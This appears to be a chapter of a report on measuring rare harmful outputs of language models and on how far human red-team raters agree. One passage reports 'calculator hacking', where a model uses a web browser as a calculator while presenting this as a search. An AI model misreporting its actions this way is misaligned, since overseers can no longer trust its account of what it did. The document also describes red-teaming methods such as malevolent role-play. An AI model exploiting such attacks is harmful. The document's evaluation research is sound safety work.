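*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close a model came to failing. A request that the model refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer on another attempt. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, calculated this chance for each request, usually from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of a specific harmful answer. They then looked at how quickly the highest chances rose as they tested more requests.

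For example, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase:

| Riskiest requests | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer |
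|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, fitting the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

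Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

The method can also help red-teamers decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues used it to predict whether a cheap attacker model making many attempts or an expensive one making few would find the riskier request. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

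Evaluators can also make failures more common and then correct the estimate for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create a less safe version of a model by changing its internal activity. The researchers sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how likely the original model is to write it, relative to the unsafe version. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those. The estimated rate for the original is then 10% / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of about this size. Sampling the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, so most outside testers can't use it.

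Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how likely a random prompt is to produce a dangerous reply, using only the model's replies. They point out that automated red-teaming can't show how common such prompts are, because it concentrates on prompts that cause failures. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction with the most severe results, generates similar prompts and repeats the process. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept and the share of the final group that crosses a danger threshold. If three rounds each keep the worst 10%, and 20% of the final group cross the threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

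Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. So far they have measured only answers that are far too long or repeat themselves, which waste computing power but don't help anyone cause harm. They build the random prompts from another model's vocabulary, so the results can be used to compare models but don't show how often real users would see a failure.

OpenAI estimates how common bad behaviour will be after a model's release by replaying old conversations. It takes ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, removes the last answer and has the new model write its own. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 types of bad behaviour. Among types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method correctly predicted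 the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the types that both could predict, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, apparently because the simulation didn't reproduce the real product's setup closely enough. For GPT-5.4, the method also did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although it did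 better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The estimates were still accurate enough to separate common failures from uncommon ones.

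OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a product that handles a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the results for the oversampling. They still want red-teaming for the rarest failures.

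Attackers are harder to forecast than ordinary users. Jones and colleagues assume that requests after release will have the same mix as those in the test, and that nobody changes their requests in response to the model's answers. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people may send a request that was too rare to appear in any test, and the developer has to measure the risk again.

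## How far human evaluators agree

Estimates of how many problems testers have missed depend on what particular evaluators reported, and other evaluators might have reported something else. Two people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the chatbot's answer was harmful. They can also test the same system separately and list different problems. Researchers have often measured agreement about red-teaming transcripts, but the best evidence on agreement between lists of problems comes from usability testing.

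### Correcting for agreement by chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of transcripts on which two raters give the same verdict. It can mislead when most transcripts are safe, because two raters who nearly always answer "safe" will nearly always agree, even if neither can recognise a harmful answer. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

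Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater gave as many "harmful" verdicts as they actually did but assigned them to transcripts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts. Both call 10 harmful and 80 safe, so they agree on 90%. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater calls five of those harmful. In total, each rater calls 15 transcripts harmful and 85 safe. If they labeled transcripts independently at random at those rates, both would say "harmful" 2.25% of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and "safe" 72.25% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so chance agreement is 74.5%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. The table compares this example with a test in which harmful answers are rarer.

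| | Harm more common | Harm rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 10 | 2 |
| Both say safe | 80 | 90 |
| They disagree (split evenly) | 10 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 74.5% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.29 |

When harm is rarer, raw agreement is slightly higher but kappa is less than half as large. Each rater called six transcripts harmful, but only two transcripts are on both lists. A developer fixing the harmful answers would get a mostly different list from each rater.

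Kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are, which makes values from different tests hard to compare. Suppose two raters each recognise 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and they make their mistakes independently. Their kappa will be about 0.72 if half the answers are harmful, but about 0.41 if only 5% are, even though their error rates are the same in both cases.

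*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports how two people labelled 120 recorded tasks by AI agents. On one question they agreed 74.2% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.31 because both usually answered "yes". Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive to this kind of imbalance, was 0.60 for the same labels. Publishing the counts behind a kappa lets readers see whether a low value reflects frequent disagreement or imbalanced answers.

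Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and a version called Fleiss's kappa handles more. Krippendorff's alpha also works for many raters, and it copes with missing ratings and with scales:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On a five-point scale, alpha can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance.

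### Agreement about red-teaming transcripts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early models by 324 paid crowdworkers in the United States. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 of these attacks and rated from 0 to 4 how well the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad". Fleiss's kappa among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' own ratings. Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. The instructions may partly explain the disagreement, since each reviewer had to decide what counted as bad.

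Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people each rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They discarded 19 raters' answers, some of whom had rushed or given every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" verdict. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and the rest were unsure.

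An in-house safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. Most of these were conversations that the expert called unsafe and the crowd called safe, which made up 30% of all conversations. The experts write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have applied a stricter or better-informed standard. Majority voting also understates the crowd's concern, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters called unsafe counts as safe.

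A small panel's majority verdict can depend heavily on who is on the panel. If 40% of people would call an answer unsafe, a random panel of three will have an unsafe majority 35% of the time, and two such panels will reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. A random panel of 104 will have an unsafe majority less than 2% of the time. The larger panel's verdict is far more consistent, but a report that gives only the verdict "safe" omits the 40% who would call the answer unsafe.

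In *STAR*, a Google project, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to choose raters who knew the subject. Medical professionals rated conversations about medicine, fact-checkers rated those about public affairs, and members of a demographic group rated attacks on that group. Two raters judged on a four-point scale whether the model had broken a given rule, and explained their answers. If their ratings differed by two or more points, an arbitrator read both explanations and gave a third rating.

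Even with this matching, alpha was only 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Raters from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most conversations had raters only from the targeted group or only from outside it, so some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations.

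Results from 2025 and 2026 vary even more. In *JailMeter* (2026), three people labelled 100 responses to jailbreaks, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests for harm to disabled people, kappa between pairs of raters averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72.

Agreement can also differ between models within one study. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had 17 people rate answers on a five-point harm scale. Alpha was 0.80 overall and 0.82 for GPT-4o's answers, but 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. If raters gave most of Claude's answers the same score, a few differences would lower alpha sharply. A follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), therefore also reports raw agreement and a measure related to AC1. For some of its ratings, agreement is high on that measure but low on alpha.

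### Whether evaluators find the same problems

To compare lists of problems, usability researchers usually calculate any-two agreement:

any-two agreement = problems both evaluators reported / problems either evaluator reported

The two evaluators in the earlier overlap estimate found 29 distinct problems between them, 6 of which they both found, so their any-two agreement is 6/29, or 21%. With more than two evaluators, any-two agreement is the average over every pair.

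MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* reports that this measure's developers considered kappa but found it wouldn't work. Kappa requires the number of cases in which both raters said no, and nobody can count the problems that neither evaluator found.

*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed 11 studies of three common methods for finding usability problems. Average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and no method was consistently better than the others. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

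Usability evaluators can find different problems even when they watch the same users. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions. The evaluators found 93 problems in total. All four found only 20% of these, and 46% were each found by only one evaluator. They agreed more about severe problems. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, the same researchers report that all four evaluators found 41% of the severe problems, and 22% were each found by only one.

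A larger study had similar results. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced professionals analysed recordings of five users. Nine watched moderated sessions, and on average each reported 33% of the problems that the nine found together. For problems that at least one of the nine considered critical or serious, the average was 50%. The other ten watched unmoderated sessions, and their averages were 32% and 40%.

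Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, collected 33 results and found a median any-two agreement of 27%. The lowest was 4%, from a test in which four teams examined a calendar program and reported 162 problems, only one of which all four found. The median was 59% for the nine results in which the evaluators had watched the same users.

Low agreement doesn't have to mean that evaluators have different standards. In the simple usability-testing model, every evaluator has the same chance *p* of finding each problem. Both members of a pair find a share *p*² of the problems, and at least one finds 2*p* − *p*², so

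expected any-two agreement = *p* / (2 − *p*)

At the average *p* of 0.31 that Nielsen and Landauer measured, two equally skilled evaluators with identical standards would both find only 18% of the problems that either of them finds, because each misses most of the problems present.

Two evaluators can agree more and still find fewer problems. In the earlier example where half the problems have a *p* of 0.60 and half have a *p* of 0.02, any-two agreement rises to 41% because both evaluators tend to find the same easy problems. But together they find fewer problems than when every *p* is 0.31.

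Any-two agreement also depends on how readily researchers merge similar findings. Sauro found only one study that explained how its researchers decided whether two reports described the same problem.

### The missing measurement for AI red-teaming

Nobody appears to have published a figure for any-two agreement between people red-teaming the same AI system. The nearest measurement is for an AI program that scans code for security flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports two runs of the program in each of 24 configurations. All the runs together found 265 flaws, and the best configuration found 160 of them in its two runs. The confirmed flaws from the two runs overlapped by 35% to 83%, depending on the model, calculated in the same way as any-two agreement. Chance alone can therefore make a single program's lists differ a lot, and people also differ in their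 skills and goals.

Ganguli and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about human evaluators. They published nearly 39,000 attacks by more than 300 crowdworkers, but report that a few Anthropic staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that were missing from that data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character. They also saw no crowdworker ask for malicious code, although the models' training data included some Python.

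Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of attacks in three exercises. They took up to 4,000 conversations from their own project, Anthropic's 2022 study and an early DEF CON event, and grouped the conversations by meaning.

| Subject of the conversations | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 1,013 | 140 | 45 |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 39 | 797 | 35 |
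| Passwords and account security | 10 | 9 | 476 |

STAR's concentration on bias is expected, because its organisers had told red-teamers to attack particular demographic groups. The other two exercises gave people more freedom, yet their participants also concentrated on different subjects. We can't calculate an agreement figure from these counts, because they cover attempts rather than problems and the exercises used different models, but red-teamers can't find the same problems if they never try the same subjects.

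AI red-teaming is probably closer to the usability studies with a median agreement of 27% than to those with 59%, because red-teamers write their own prompts instead of watching a shared recording, and the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. OpenAI could check this roughly by comparing the problems found by AISI and the four private organisations that tested GPT-5.6, since they presumably kept lists. Fixes made between rounds of testing would reduce the overlap between those lists, so a better study would give several teams the same frozen version, the same brief and the same number of hours.

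### Why evaluators disagree

Vague criteria are a common cause of disagreement. Hertzum and Jacobsen concluded that when evaluators have no clear definition of a problem, they may accept anything as one. AI red-teaming often lacks clear definitions too. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. Most of the rest borrowed a definition or let a model judge decide.

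Even detailed instructions can leave some cases unclear. STAR's raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules. They also disagreed about conversations in which the model behaved well until the attacker tricked it, because some raters blamed the attacker. An extra sentence in the instructions could settle either question in a way that reading the transcripts more carefully wouldn't.

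Evaluators also have different goals. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. Their professional backgrounds influenced whether they saw the work as exploring a model or as classifying its failures. Someone exploring a model might spend a day on one strange answer rather than try to cover every category on a list, as someone classifying failures would.

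Raters sometimes lack the knowledge that a judgement requires. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their crowdworkers could tell whether instructions for a bomb or a drug were any good. Wan and colleagues note that a rater who can program may be able to judge a piece of code but accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history. Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, because two people who know no chemistry can agree that a useless recipe is dangerous.

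People may also agree about which answers are worse but disagree about how bad an answer must be to count as harmful. In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), two people and a model judge rated answers from an automated red-teaming study. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.96 for the American sample and 0.65 for the Indian one, where one person was much stricter than the other. Lowering the score that counted as harmful from 4 to 3 raised the Indian figure to 0.985. Similarly, DisaBench raters' typical harm scores for the prompts differed by up to two points, but the raters ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order.

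Usability evaluators disagree about severity more than this. In the 2014 study, 24% to 30% of the problems that several evaluators reported were rated critical by one evaluator and minor by another. In the 1998 study, each of the four evaluators chose the ten most severe problems from the full set of 93, and no problem appeared on all four lists. Developers usually repair the most severe problems first, so two red teams that report the same weaknesses could still give a developer different priorities.

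The way researchers ask the question also affects which examples evaluators disagree on. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge the quality of the same chatbot answers in two ways, by scoring each answer and by choosing the better of two. Agreement was similar, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.43, but only about a quarter of the examples that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. Most of these examples therefore weren't ambiguous in themselves.

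The students were also inconsistent with themselves. In 60% of cases, a student preferred the answer that they had scored higher. Two students agreed with each other 54% to 59% of the time, depending on the format. The instructions were deliberately general and the students judged quality rather than harm, but the result suggests that some disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

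### What calibration, rubrics and arbitration achieve

Calibration means training raters to apply the criteria the same way before their verdicts count. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, describes a typical procedure. Raters read a guide to 48 specific risks and study three worked examples for each broad category: one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. They then label 15 or 30 practice cases separately and discuss their disagreements. Only those who match at least 80% of the organisers' labels can start the actual rating.

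Such training can remove misunderstandings, but it also teaches raters the organisers' view and excludes people who keep rejecting it, so high agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the organisers' view is right.

Rubrics divide a broad judgement into specific questions, and two studies of mental-health chatbots suggest that agreement depends heavily on which questions are chosen. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who used a rubric called VERA-MH to rate simulated conversations with users who might be suicidal had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that narrowing the rubric's questions and arranging them in a flow helped model judges agree with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

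In the other study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight general factors. They also used a rubric they had calibrated, but they scored only 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure of agreement for which researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage.

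The studies used different responses and different statistics, so the rubrics may not explain the whole gap. Narrow questions can also miss serious failures. Raters will easily agree on whether a chatbot gave a crisis hotline number, but a chatbot could give the number and still handle the conversation badly.

Agreement can improve somewhat when raters label the same tasks a second time. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two raters independently relabelled all 120 tasks on the question that had caused the most trouble, and raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%. They still disagreed on at least one of three questions for 62 tasks, and settled those disagreements in a meeting.

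Arbitration gives every transcript a single verdict, but that verdict may depend on who arbitrates. In DisaBench, the two raters of each response agreed on 382 of 525 responses and judged 17.5% of those harmful. A fifth rater then decided the 143 disputed cases and called 57 of them harmful, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. The rate would have been 13% if that rater had called all the disputed responses safe, and 40% if they had called them all harmful. Dropping the disputed cases would have lowered the rate to 17.5%, because the arbitrator found harm in them more than twice as often as the raters found it in the rest. Publishing the range alongside the final rate would show how much the result depends on one person.

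### Error to remove, or information about harm

Some disagreement between evaluators is useful for finding problems. A second evaluator who returns the same list as the first confirms it but adds no new problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators because nobody can eliminate the evaluator effect, the tendency of different evaluators to find different problems in the same system. Sauro argues that different perspectives can be a strength. It is less clear what to do when people disagree about the same transcript.

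One view is that most of this disagreement is error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reanalyses harm ratings from the PluriHarms dataset and finds that raters gave very different scores, sometimes 100 points apart, to dangerous requests that differed only in wording. Such ratings may not express settled opinions. If so, the remedy is to write clearer questions and have experts check the answers.

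*PluriHarms* (2026), the study that collected the ratings, reports by contrast that judgements of harm depend on both the request and the rater, and that a model predicts ratings better when it adapts to the individual than when it aims for a consensus. Knowing who the rater was wouldn't help if raters differed only by random error. Both findings can be true, because a person with stable values can still react to a change of wording. The raters were all in the United States and judged requests rather than answers, so the findings may not apply to raters in other countries or to red-teaming transcripts, which include answers.

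STAR provides more direct evidence that disagreement between raters can be informative. Raters from a targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Other raters seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more willing to excuse an answer that included a disclaimer. These are consistent differences in what people notice, and a majority vote can hide them. Suppose 10 of 100 raters belong to the group that an answer mocks. If eight of those 10 and nine of the other 90 call it hateful, the answer passes with 83% of the vote, even though most raters from the mocked group objected.

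Weidinger and colleagues accept that such differences are informative, but argue that red-teaming has to end in a clear safety recommendation. They therefore use an arbitrator but keep all three ratings, so that others can later see who objected and why.

How to handle disagreement depends on what the raters are judging. One chemist's answer should outweigh a hundred votes from non-chemists on whether a recipe would produce a poison, because that is a question of fact. Whether a joke demeans disabled people depends much more on how disabled people receive it. The psychiatrists' disagreement is harder to classify because all three were experts, and each had a coherent clinical philosophy that led to different ratings. An average of their scores might describe a standard that none of them would use. A developer in that position has to choose a clinical approach and state which one the test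 applies.

Testers can roughly estimate how much disagreement is error by giving raters a few transcripts twice without telling them that any are repeats. If raters often contradict themselves, the task or the criteria need revising. If they repeat their verdicts but still differ from one another, more training may only hide a real difference of opinion. In that case, publishing the individual ratings lets each developer set its own threshold. The developer of a homework helper for children might treat an answer as unsafe if one rater in five objects, while the developer of a tool for novelists might require a majority.
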